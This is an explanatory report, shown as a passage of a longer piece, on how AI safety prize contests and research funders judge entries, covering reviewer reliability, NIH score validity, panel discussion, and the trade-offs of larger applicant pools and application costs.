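Entries that could be tested still needed expert judgement. In the Inverse Scaling Prize, experiments could show whether larger models did worse, but not whether that mattered. The organisers withheld $200,000 in higher prizes because they doubted that the results were important enough. In SafeBench, too, somebody had to decide whether a benchmark measured anything important. Testing mainly helps by removing entries that don't work before experts spend time on the rest, and by letting other people correct the judges afterwards.

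Mistakes in judging are harder to settle when the entry is an idea than when it is a dataset, which can be tested again. After the ELK results, one entrant argued in public that ARC's counterexample did not apply to his proposal. An organiser replied that he might have misunderstood the proposal and asked for a more precise description. ARC's list of counterexamples made its decisions more consistent than a general request for good ideas would have, but each reader still had to judge whether a counterexample applied.

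The organisers of the four main contests do not seem to have published how many hours the judging took. If two experts had each spent an hour on every ELK proposal, the reading would have taken 394 hours, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person. The real figure could be far lower, since an expert can reject some proposals in minutes. But ARC also offered to comment on outlines, and it gave lack of time as its reason for not correcting mistakes in the awards.

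Volunteers did some of the reviewing. McKenzie and colleagues thanked 17 people for reviewing entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize. Two of them, Thomas Larsen and Peter Barnett, were also first-round judges for the AI Alignment Awards. This suggests that organisers drew on a fairly small group of qualified people, whose time may be scarcer than prize money.

### Were the winners newcomers, and did they stay?

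The Alignment Research Center (ARC) said that a major purpose of its Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. It did not publish how many winners were new to AI safety. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* named most of the first eight winners, who shared $70,000 after ARC had assessed 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC would have given Holden Karnofsky another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. Sam Marks, who won $20,000, was working on AI safety at Anthropic when he spoke at the gpt-oss symposium in 2025. His career is encouraging, but it does not show that the prize brought him into the field or kept him there.

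In the other contests, many of the winners already had strong research connections. The Inverse Scaling winners included people at Stanford, MIT and the University of Toronto, and one at FAR AI, where some of the organisers worked. There were also entrants from small research groups and one who stayed anonymous. Stanford students built Cybench under the guidance of senior professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. The AI Alignment Awards gave $6,000 to a paper that Ethan Perez, a contest adviser, wrote with three colleagues, and divided the money among the other three. Some of these people may have been new to AI safety, but nobody seems to have published a count.

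An older contest suggests that prizes can also put newcomers off. *Announcement*, by Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, reports that the first round of the AI Alignment Prize attracted more than 40 entries. The organisers were so pleased that they tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. The fourth round drew about 30 fewer entries. A participant commenting on the fourth-round *Announcement* guessed that some people had tried once and become discouraged because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could produce. He had felt this way himself in the second round. The novelty may also have worn off. The organisers could have learned more by asking the people who did not come back.

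## How well do reviewers and panels tell strong proposals from weak ones?

Reviewers are fairly good at spotting seriously flawed proposals but much worse at ranking the good ones, and most funding decisions are choices among good proposals. Researchers have tested reviewers by comparing different reviewers' scores for the same proposal (reliability) and by comparing scores with how the research turned out (predictive validity). Low reliability limits predictive validity, because a score that depends mainly on who read the proposal can't predict much about the research.

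### Measuring reliability

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not between reviewers. Researchers usually estimate it with a statistic called the intraclass correlation, which normally falls between 0 and 1. Suppose three reviewers score three proposals from 1 (poor) to 7 (excellent):

| | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 | Average |
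|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Proposal B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proposal C | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

The variance of the scores around each proposal's average measures the disagreement. The squared distances from the average add up to 2 for A, 0 for B and 6 for C, or 8 in total. Dividing by 6 (nine scores minus three averages) gives a variance of 1.33.

The three averages have a variance of 1, but some of this is luck, because three other reviewers would have produced different averages. A single score has a random variance of 1.33, and an average of three scores has a third of that, or 0.44. That leaves 0.56 for real differences between the proposals. The intraclass correlation is 0.56 / (0.56 + 1.33) = 0.29, so about 29 percent of the variation in scores comes from the proposals. A real study would need far more than three proposals to estimate this well. Even a high figure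 would not prove the reviewers right, since they might all share a mistaken view.

Averaging more reviews helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k independent reviews:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.3, three reviews have a reliability of 0.9 / 1.6 = 0.56, and six have 1.8 / 2.5 = 0.72. It takes seven to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability.

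Whether an applicant wins can therefore depend heavily on which reviewers read the proposal. In the earlier hypothetical call, the funder could afford 50 of 500 proposals. If scores follow a bell curve and a single review has a reliability of 0.3, two separate groups of three reviewers would have only about 18 of their 50 winners in common. Two groups of six would have about 24 in common.

### How much reviewers agree

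*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) draws on 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. The researchers had set out their predictions and methods beforehand in a *Registered report protocol* (2025), which made it harder to select convenient results. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with the Foundation Dam, one of the four funders.

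The main analysis covered 89,284 reviews, after the researchers removed records with missing data and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews. The Research Council of Norway supplied 84 percent of the remaining reviews, so the results mostly describe one large public funder.

On a scale from 1 to 7, a reviewer's score typically differed by 0.57 points from the application's average. Because most applications scored around 5, half a point could move one a long way up or down the ranking. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 at the Foundation Dam to 0.29 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. The funders averaged between 3.5 and 4.7 reviews per application, which raised reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, they would have needed 8 to 14 reviews per application, or 4,000 to 7,000 reviews for 500 full proposals, which few funders could organise.

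Earlier studies of single reviews found similar reliability. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a range of 0.17 to 0.37 for the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 for the Austrian Science Fund. Figures for single reviews are not directly comparable with figures for an average of several. By the Spearman-Brown formula, Austria's 0.26 would rise to 0.51 if three reviews were averaged, about the same as the Norwegian averages.

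Some results are much worse. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) cites a summary of seven studies in which the reliability of averaged scores ranged from zero to 0.50. A reliability of zero means that two reviewers of the same application agree no more than two reviewers of different applications. But several of these studies included only strong applications, such as the top 18 percent. Those who compiled the summary also analysed the full range of applications from two other sources and found reliabilities of 0.61 and 0.64.

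Studies of only the best proposals understate reliability because those proposals are more alike. Suppose real differences between proposals contribute 0.3 to the variance of scores and reviewers contribute 0.7, so that reliability is 0.3. If a study keeps only the best proposals and the real differences shrink to 0.1, reliability would fall to 0.1 / 0.8, or about 0.13, even though reviewers disagreed no more than before. Something similar happened at the Foundation Dam. Its reviewers differed by fewer points than those of any other funder in the Norwegian study, but its applications also received the most similar scores, so its reliability was the lowest.

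This objection is less reassuring for a funder that can support only one proposal in ten, because such a funder mostly has to choose among good proposals. High reliability across the full range may only mean that reviewers recognise the bad ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund in 81 to 82 percent of cases among the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent among the best. Part of the gap comes from where the researchers set the cut-off. The two reviewers' scores differed by more points on the poorer applications, but usually fell on the same side of the cut-off.

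### Why reviewers disagree

Differences in how harshly reviewers mark explain little of their disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues attributed only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement to stable differences between reviewers, and adjusting scores to remove harshness and generosity reduced disagreement by about 1.5 percent. In the table, for example, Reviewer 3's average of 5.3 is close to the others' averages of 5 and 4.7, and the disagreement comes almost entirely from Reviewer 3 liking proposal C.

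Differences in how much applications divided reviewers accounted for 24 percent of the variation. Differences between funders accounted for another 17 percent, but nearly all of this disappeared when the analysis excluded the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers. Another 55 percent was unexplained, which includes how a particular reviewer reacts to a particular proposal.

Specialists chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15 percent more than general panel members did, although the researchers had expected them to agree more. Specialists may know about more of the disputed questions in their field, or funders may send them the most complicated applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for examining an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members. All these effects are small, since even the 15 percent difference is less than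 a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale.

Reviewers also attach different importance to the same criteria. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, interviewed reviewers for French hospital research grants. All considered the recommended criteria useful, but 12 of 34 put originality first, 10 put methodology first and 4 put feasibility first, while some gave every criterion the same weight. An original proposal with a weak method would therefore get quite different scores from reviewers who agreed on its strengths and weaknesses.

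A reviewer may score the same proposal differently on a second reading. Schmaling and Gallo asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented medical research applications, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. The intraclass correlation between a reviewer's two overall scores was 0.61 for an application with no stated weaknesses and zero for one with risky methods. The zero may be partly due to chance, because only 26 people rescored that application and the correlation was 0.62 for another in which both the methods and the investigator looked risky. The reviewers also read summaries instead of full proposals, so they had less information on which to base a stable opinion.

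### Can funders train reviewers to agree?

The Foundation Dam tried giving reviewers feedback on their scoring. Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues (2021), in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, randomly divided 42 of its reviewers into two groups. Each reviewer in one group received a one-page report comparing their scores with the whole committee's, and a second report during the next round, while they could still change their scores. The other group received a single report on how the committee as a whole had scored.

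Individual feedback made no detectable difference to agreement on scores compared with general feedback. The average gap between two reviewers of the same proposal, on a ten-point scale, fell from 2.2 to 1.9 with individual reports and from 2.0 to 1.8 with general ones. Since everyone received some feedback, the trial cannot show whether the reports caused these improvements or the reviewers had gained experience. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from individual reports. Still, 17 of the 18 reviewers who answered wanted the individual reports again.

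This is roughly what we would expect from the later Norwegian results. A report telling reviewers that they mark too harshly can correct only a small part of the disagreement, because it doesn't help them interpret a particular proposal. In another experiment that the researchers cite, a training course that included an 11-minute video raised reliability from 0.61 to 0.89. But its participants only had to match written descriptions to the right ratings, which is much easier than reviewing proposals.

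Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent systematic review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works. They put more hope in clearer criteria, examples of what each score means, and more reviews per application, though they expect only gradual improvement. Adding reviewers is expensive, but it is the only one of these remedies with a predictable effect.

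### Do scores predict how the research turns out?

The largest body of evidence on how well review scores predict a project's later success comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Its committees give each application a percentile score, roughly the percentage of applications that did as well or better, so low scores are good.

Among more than 130,000 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008, those with better review scores tended to have better results. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that grants with scores one standard deviation worse led to 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact publications and 14 percent fewer follow-on patents. The relationship remained after the analysts allowed for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution, which suggests that reviewers learned something from the proposals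 that they could not have learned from a CV.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that many of these grants had scores too poor to win funding today. They reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because the NIH seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in citations.

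If one grant is picked at random from the more-cited half of this group and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better clearly stood out. Even this may be partly because well-known researchers could attract both good scores and citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17 percent produced no citations.

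The two analyses use the same data, and their results are more compatible than they sound. Fang and colleagues estimated that each percentile point was associated with about 10 citations, so grants ten points apart would differ by nearly 100 citations on average, in a group where half had fewer than 128. But citations vary so much between grants that a score is a poor predictor of how many any one grant will produce. Following the scores could therefore make a considerable difference to an agency that makes thousands of grants, but might not make a noticeable one to a foundation that makes ten.

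Some of that average difference may not reflect reviewers' judgement. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the NIH was becoming more selective. Newer grants would therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the original analysis still found a relationship when it compared grants from the same year and committee.

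### Range restriction

Studies of funded grants probably understate how well reviewers tell strong proposals from weak ones, because they leave out most of the proposals that reviewers considered weak. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) illustrates this problem, called range restriction, with a test for trainee pilots. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training. When the training school accepted only the top-scoring 13 percent of applicants, the correlation fell to 0.18. The test was as good as before, but everyone accepted had done well on it, so the differences between their scores were small compared with everything else that affects whether a person learns to fly.

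The NIH is about as selective. In 2007 and 2008, it funded 17.4 percent of the 39,337 new applications that Lindner and Nakamura examined, and 97 percent of the successful ones had scores of 30 or better. Its staff chose about 15 percent of the grants out of order, over applications with better scores. They looked for applications that seemed stronger than their scores and often negotiated changes before funding them. The funded applications with poor scores were therefore better than most others with the same scores, which makes the reviewers look less accurate than they were.

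Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH centre that managed most of these reviews, so they had an interest in defending them. Their statistical point is sound but only a partial defence. Range restriction explains why a useful test can look weak among the people who passed it, but it doesn't make the test better at choosing between them. A funder that can support only a tenth of its applicants still has to choose between a proposal scored 8 and one scored 15, and the NIH data give little reason to think reviewers can do this well.

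To measure predictive validity properly, a funder would have to support a random sample of all proposals, including those its reviewers thought were bad. Lindner and Nakamura said in 2015 that no one had yet done an appropriate test.

### Citations as a measure of success

All the NIH studies also rely on counts of publications, citations or patents, which are poor measures of research quality. Lindner and Nakamura argue that scientists cite papers largely to support an argument, so papers with strong positive results receive more citations than equally relevant papers that found little or nothing. Some studies with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong.

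If the two statisticians from the earlier example showed carefully that their monitoring program fails, they might save other people years of work but attract few citations. A reviewer who had recommended the project would look mistaken if judged by those citations. Such errors in measuring success weaken the correlation between reviewers' scores and measured success, so reviewers could be somewhat better than the NIH figures suggest. They could also be worse, if both reviewers and citing authors favour fashionable subjects. Nobody can tell from citation counts which is the case.

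### What panel discussion changes

Funders hold panel meetings partly because they hope discussion will correct mistakes in the individual reviews. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, tested how much these meetings change, using 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme for training researchers and helping them move between countries. Three reviewers scored each proposal separately and then met in Brussels to agree on a final score. Pina worked for the agency that ran the programme.

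The meetings changed the scores very little. The correlation between the average of the three original scores and the final score was 0.957. The two differed by less than 2 points out of 100 for 61 percent of proposals, and by 10 points or more for only 1.5 percent. Even when one reviewer had disagreed sharply with the other two, the correlation was 0.91. These figures may understate the meetings' effect on funding decisions, because a small change can determine whether a proposal near the cut-off is funded. But a funder could probably save money by averaging the scores for most proposals and calling a meeting only when reviewers disagree sharply or the proposal is near the cut-off.

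Discussion can also make panels seem more accurate than they are. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that it is associated with more agreement within panels but less between them. One likely reason is that panel members influence each other. If a respected member of one panel praises a proposal, the others may raise their scores, while a forceful objection in another panel may lead its members to lower theirs. Each panel then appears united, but the applicant's result depends more on which panel reviewed the proposal.

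When a panel reports only one agreed score, nobody can see how far apart its members were. Funders can at least record individual scores before the meeting and ask why any changed. A reviewer may have a good reason, such as learning that the proposal contains evidence they had missed, or a bad one, such as deferring to the most senior person in the room.

### Are reviewers biased against novel ideas?

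Critics often complain that funding agencies prefer safe, incremental research. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) discuss one possible cause, that agencies typically base decisions on a simple average of reviewers' scores. A proposal scored 7, 7 and 2 averages 5.3 and loses to one that all three reviewers score 6. If important new ideas tend to divide reviewers, averaging will count against them even if no reviewer dislikes novelty.

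Reviewers' concern with methods may count against new ideas too. NIH reviewers scored applications on five criteria, including innovation, and gave an overall score. Schmaling and Gallo cite a study in which the overall score was most closely related to the score for "approach", meaning the scientific methods, with a correlation of 0.84. In their own experiment, when an application had risky methods, the correlation with the overall score was 0.70 for approach and 0.28 for innovation. This difference is partly due to the design, because they varied how risky the methods were but not how novel the idea was. Still, someone with a new idea usually has less preliminary evidence that the method will work, which gives reviewers more flaws to find.

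Reviewers with more expertise would not necessarily solve the problem, because they may understand a new idea better but can also think of more ways for it to fail. The Norwegian results suggest they would disagree slightly more, which would hurt an unusual proposal if the funder averaged the scores.

The NIH results are some evidence against a strong bias towards safe research. Proposals with better scores led to more high-impact publications, and the relationship was, if anything, stronger for these publications than for citations in general. This would be unlikely if reviewers had consistently marked down the most promising risky projects. However, the results cover only funded proposals, so they are little help in judging how reviewers treated the original ideas they rejected. A highly cited paper also need not come from a risky project, since it may be an excellent contribution to a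 well-established line of work.

### Can disagreement be useful?

Some disagreement among reviewers is useful to a funder. Funders often choose reviewers because they know different things, and reviewers who all give the same score may be too alike to notice what the others have missed. Suppose one reviewer of the statisticians' proposal is an expert on experimental design and another on AI monitoring. If the first gives it a high score and the second a low one, the statisticians can probably run a good experiment but may have chosen the wrong one. The funder would miss this if it looked only at the average score.

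Hesselberg and colleagues accept that such differences can be valuable but argue that too much disagreement makes decisions unreliable, whatever its cause. They give the example of a thermometer whose readings, taken moments apart, differ by 3°C. There may be a good explanation for the difference, but nobody should use that thermometer to decide whether a patient has a fever. Similarly, applicants have reason to complain if replacing two reviewers would probably reverse a funding decision, even when every review was thoughtful.

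Both arguments can be right, because disagreement is useful only if the funder finds out what caused it. When reviewers disagree about a fact, such as whether somebody has already done the experiment, staff can check. When they agree on the facts but weigh originality and feasibility differently, the funder can decide which matters more for this call and apply the same rule to every proposal. Many close cases will remain. Fang and colleagues suggested that the NIH could stop ranking the strongest fifth of applications and choose among them at random or according to its own priorities.

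## Does a larger pool of applicants lead to better choices?

A larger pool will usually contain more excellent proposals, but the funder benefits only if its reviewers can find them. If the amount of reviewing is fixed, each extra application reduces the time reviewers can spend on the others. Most of the evidence for larger pools comes from competitions where this was not a serious problem, because the work was easy to check or there was money for many winners.

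### Solvers from distant fields

Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied who solved the problems that companies posted on InnoCentive. The companies' own scientists had already failed to solve most of the 166 problems. InnoCentive announced the problems to as many as 80,000 people, and the companies judged the solutions without knowing who had sent them. The companies received acceptable solutions to 49 problems, or 30 percent. In another case that Jeppesen and Lakhani cite, a physicist used principles from electromagnetism to solve a difficult chemical engineering problem.

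To find out whether outsiders generally did well, they surveyed the 993 people who had submitted solutions and received 320 usable replies. Respondents rated how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Each additional point was associated with 3.3 percent better odds of winning. The effect was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out people who had worked in teams. Winners were also about twice as likely as losers to answer the survey, and respondents rated the distance after the contest, when winners might remember the problem as further from their field than it was.

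Women were more likely to win than men, though only seven women in the survey had won. Jeppesen and Lakhani had predicted the difference because many talented women have been kept out of central positions in science.

Nearly two-thirds of the respondents had a doctorate, and most winners built on solutions that they or others had already developed. The study is therefore better evidence for inviting experienced people from other fields, such as the two statisticians in the earlier example, than for inviting beginners.

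The wide invitation created little work for the judges. On average, 241 people read the full description of a problem, but only ten submitted a solution. Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on a problem and losers 33, so most people who doubted their chances presumably didn't try. Solved problems attracted an average of 17 submissions and unsolved ones 7, which is consistent with breadth helping, but easier problems probably also attract more submissions.

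The companies could also check each submission against criteria they had written in advance, which is much easier than judging a plan.

### Letting applicants choose the topic

A funder can also widen a call by letting applicants decide what to work on. The US Air Force has long paid small firms to research narrowly specified topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added "Open" calls, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It kept running the older "Conventional" competitions alongside them, and evaluators scored both kinds on the same criteria.

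*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly missed one. The budget determined the cut-off, so firms just above and below it should have been similar, and later differences between them were probably due to the award. The main analysis covered 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an award from the programme. It followed them until early 2023.

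An Open award raised a firm's chance of getting a military contract outside the programme by 11 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points and of obtaining a patent by 9 points. A Conventional award had no positive effect on any of these, even though it was worth about $150,000, compared with $50,000 for an Open award. Conventional awards did seem to make firms more likely to win further awards from the same programme, but the evidence for this is weaker.

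The results might have differed because the Open calls attracted somewhat different firms. Nearly 10 percent of Open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2 percent of Conventional applicants, and fewer Open applicants had held defence contracts. So Howell and colleagues looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition and later to an Open one. In this group, too, Open awards led to more military contracts and more original patents, though the effect on venture capital was no longer clear. Within the Conventional programme, awards on less specific topics also had better effects on patenting. Both results suggest that firms had useful ideas that they could not propose under the narrow topics.

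The size of these effects is uncertain, and one of the researchers worked for the Air Force. The outcomes are also commercial, so they are weak evidence about research whose main product is knowledge. More importantly, the study did not test what happens when more people compete for the same money. Open calls received 275 proposals on average and funded nearly half of them, while Conventional calls received 14 and funded about a sixth. A foundation that can fund only 20 of 275 proposals has a much harder choice.

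### The trade-off between breadth and scrutiny

Suppose a funder can make 20 awards and pay for 600 reviews, however many people apply. With 100 applicants, it can get six reviews of each proposal and fund one in five. With 600 applicants, it can get only one review of each and fund one in thirty. The larger pool gives the funder more proposals to choose from but less information about each.

We can compare the two effects if we assume that the true quality of proposals follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). Measure quality in standard deviations above the average of the pool. If the funder could see true quality and funded the best share p of the proposals, their average quality would be

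i = φ(z) / p

where z is the cut-off that leaves a share p above it and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. This average, i, is called the selection intensity. For the top tenth, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so i is 1.755.

In practice, the funder sees only the average of k reviewers' scores. The top tenth of these scores will also average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, but some will be high through luck. The correlation between score and true quality is the square root of r_k, the reliability of the averaged score, which comes from the Spearman-Brown formula in the previous section. The true quality of the chosen proposals is therefore closer to the pool's average than their scores are:

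expected quality of the funded set = i × √r_k

With 200 applicants, three reviews per applicant and a single-review reliability of 0.3, √r_k is 0.75, so the expected quality is 1.755 × 0.75 = 1.32.

| Applicants | Reviews each | Share funded | i | √r_k | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 20% | 1.40 | 0.85 | 1.19 |
| 200 | 3 | 10% | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| 300 | 2 | 6.7% | 1.94 | 0.68 | 1.32 |
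| 600 | 1 | 3.3% | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.22 |

Doubling the pool from 100 to 200 improves the funded set by 0.13 standard deviations. Another 100 applicants make no difference, and doubling from 300 to 600 loses most of the gain. Any pool between about 150 and 400 comes within 0.04 standard deviations of the maximum, so a funder doesn't need to hit the best number exactly.

The best size for an applicant pool depends mainly on how reliable each review is. If a single check had a reliability of 0.9, as a good laboratory test might, expected quality would rise from 1.39 with 100 applicants to 2.11 with 600, using 600 checks in both cases. This helps explain why a company with clear criteria can safely broadcast a problem to 80,000 people, while a funder that relies on reviewers' opinions of research plans should be more careful.

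*When Should a Principal Delegate to an Agent in Selection Processes?* (2025) describes a hiring model in which employers also see only a noisy signal of quality. When applications cost more to review, employers review fewer of them, and the people they hire are worse on average.

### When the assumptions change

The next table shows what happens when the number of reviews isn't fixed or the extra applicants differ from the original ones. In the last two columns, the budget is still 600 reviews, but the first 100 applicants come from the original pool and the rest are newcomers who are weaker by half a standard deviation on average. In the last column, the newcomers' quality also varies 1.5 times as much. The figures in both columns are relative to the average of the original 100.

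| Applicants | Original case | Three reviews each | Weaker newcomers | Weaker, more varied newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.19 | 1.05 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 200 | 1.32 | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.54 |
| 300 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 1.04 | 1.68 |
| 600 | 1.22 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 1.74 |

If the funder gets three reviews of every proposal, the funded set keeps improving as the pool grows. But 600 proposals would need 1,800 reviews, and the funder might struggle to find enough reviewers. If it gives the same reviewers more to read, they may become less accurate. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) presents a model in which reviewers' errors grow with their workload, an assumption based on data from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

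One solution is to ask applicants to review each other, so that the supply of reviewers grows with the pool. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) recommends this for machine-learning conferences. It cites the ALMA observatory, where astronomers applying for telescope time rank each other's short proposals in sets of ten. Over five rounds and more than 8,000 proposals, the rankings varied about as much as panel members' individual scores had before discussion. But grant applicants might be tempted to mark down their rivals, and people new to a field may not be good judges of it.

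When the reviewing budget is fixed, a wider call leads to worse choices if the newcomers are weaker on average and no more varied. A gap of 0.3 standard deviations is enough to cancel the benefit of going from 100 applicants to 200. This happens because the funder moves reviews from a stronger group to a weaker one, and sometimes funds a newcomer who scored well by luck.

The result reverses if newcomers' proposals also vary more in quality. A varied group has more very good proposals as well as more very bad ones, and the funder only has to pay for the good ones. Greater variation seems plausible for a call that attracts both accomplished economists and people who have just heard of the subject. However, the calculation assumes that reviewers judge newcomers as accurately as anyone else, which is probably too optimistic.

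Newcomers may be weaker in some calls and not in others, and a funder could learn something about this by comparing their scores with those of other applicants. Judging by their patents, the Air Force's Open applicants were not obviously weaker. About 15 percent already had a patent, compared with 12 percent of Conventional applicants, and the quality of their patents was similar.

The formula also assumes that reviewers share no bias, such as a preference for fashionable subjects. Averaging would not remove a shared bias, and Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts a taste shared by every reader as quality. If half of what reviewers agree on were taste unrelated to quality, every figure in the first table would fall by 29 percent, and the best result would be 0.93 instead of 1.32. The best pool size would stay the same, but the gain from reaching it would be smaller. A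 shared bias against unfamiliar applicants would be worse, since the funder would attract newcomers, pay to review their proposals and then reject the good ones.

Assuming a normal distribution may understate the value of a larger pool. In *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note that research results are highly skewed and very productive outcomes are rare. If a few proposals are worth far more than the rest, a larger pool is more likely to include one. But reviewers would still have to recognise it, and the evidence on how they rank good proposals is not encouraging.

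### What applicants spend

The calculation so far includes only the funder's costs, but applicants' costs are usually higher. Schweiger and colleagues cite an Australian estimate that applicants bore 85 percent of the cost of a funding competition, while reviewing and decisions accounted for 10 percent and administration for 5 percent.

If each proposal takes 116 hours, the figure from the NSF survey mentioned earlier, 200 applicants competing for 20 awards would spend 23,200 hours, or 1,160 hours per award. With 600 applicants for the same 20 awards, the total would be 3,480 hours per award. If each grant funds two years of one researcher's time, or about 3,500 hours, the 600 applicants would together spend about as much time applying as the grants provide for research.

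Going from 200 applicants to 300 would take another 11,600 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. In the original case above, this extra work does not improve the funded set. The funder may not notice the extra work, because none of it appears in its accounts.

Some real calls have had far worse odds. Schweiger and colleagues describe a private call in computer science that funded 2 of 1,090 applications, with $120,000 to give away. If each application cost more than $110 to prepare, the applicants together spent more than the funder gave. An hour or two of a computer scientist's time could easily cost that much.

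These figures may be inaccurate because they rely on researchers' memory of their own hours. Writing a proposal can also improve an idea, and an applicant may be able to send a rejected proposal to another funder. But *Reforming competitive global public health funding* argues that global health organisations can rarely reuse failed proposals, and that smaller and newer ones also have to spend heavily to learn funders' procedures. A call meant to reach newcomers may therefore be most expensive for them.

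The hours per proposal may also depend on how many awards there are. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models researchers who decide how much work to put into a proposal by weighing the effort against their chance of winning. In the model, stronger proposals take more work, but a researcher with a better idea can write an equally strong proposal with less effort.

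Suppose reviewers can perfectly judge how strong a proposal is, and the best idea the funder cannot afford would produce research worth 1,000 hours of its owner's time. That person would spend up to 1,000 hours on a proposal that was certain to win. The winners must therefore write proposals that would take this person more than 1,000 hours to match. If the funder cuts the number of awards, the best unfunded idea will be better, perhaps worth 2,000 hours, and the winners will have to write even stronger proposals.

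As the number of awards falls, the funded ideas get better, but the work needed to win eventually grows faster than the value of those ideas. In the extreme case of one award and very many applicants, the effort of applying cancels out the whole benefit of the research. Reviewers' mistakes reduce this problem, because there is little point in perfecting a proposal if reviewers can't tell the difference. Prestige and promotion make it worse, since they give researchers more reason to compete without improving the research. In some of Gross and Bergstrom's examples, the competition then does science more harm than good.

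The model's examples are not fitted to data, so a funder cannot use it to work out the success rate at which a real competition becomes wasteful. It also leaves out the time reviewers spend. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that shorter forms may not save much time. In 2014, Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council halved the length of an application, and researchers then spent more time on their proposals. This is only one case, and other things may have changed that year. A 300-word expression of interest would probably save more time than a form cut in half, because there is less for an applicant to polish.

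### Whom does each limit exclude?

A funder that expects too many applications can limit how many each person submits, which people or institutions may apply, or what they may propose.

Some researchers may submit extra proposals because their rivals do. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Each scientist improves their chances by submitting more proposals, but if everyone submits twice as many, their chances stay roughly the same and their work doubles. A compulsory limit could therefore save time without reducing anyone's chance of funding. The NIH now limits how many applications a researcher can submit in a year.

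A cap on applications per person limits how many ideas prolific applicants can submit without excluding anyone. Its effect depends on how low it is. ICLR's cap for 2027 is 20 papers per author, and Arbuzov and colleagues report that fewer than 0.2 percent of ICLR authors exceeded that number in the previous cycle.

They simulated a much stricter cap, under which each lead author submitted only the two papers they thought were best. This saved 24 percent of reviewing hours, and the papers that authors held back were worse on average. But the conference lost about 6 percent of the papers in the top 3 percent. Newcomers led 29 percent of the blocked papers and made up about 29 percent of the authors, so the cap did not affect them disproportionately.

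Requiring an earlier success is much harder on newcomers. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a rule that every paper must have an author with a past acceptance. New authors led 68 percent of the papers it blocked. The rule saved only 10 percent of reviewing hours, and the blocked papers were about as good as the others. This was partly because past acceptances in the simulation came from the same unreliable reviewing, so they were weak evidence of an author's ability. The simulation covers conference papers, and the study argues for a different reform. Still, a grant funder that requires previous grants would face the same problem if its earlier decisions were not very accurate.

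Under an institutional quota, each university can submit only one or two proposals, which moves much of the work of selection from the funder to the universities. A strong researcher at a large university may lose to a colleague, while a weaker one at a small university gets through without competition. Universities may also favour people whom senior colleagues already know. People without an institution can't apply unless the funder makes an exception for them. Quotas are therefore a poor fit for a call meant to find people outside established networks, unless the funder reserves places for independent applicants.

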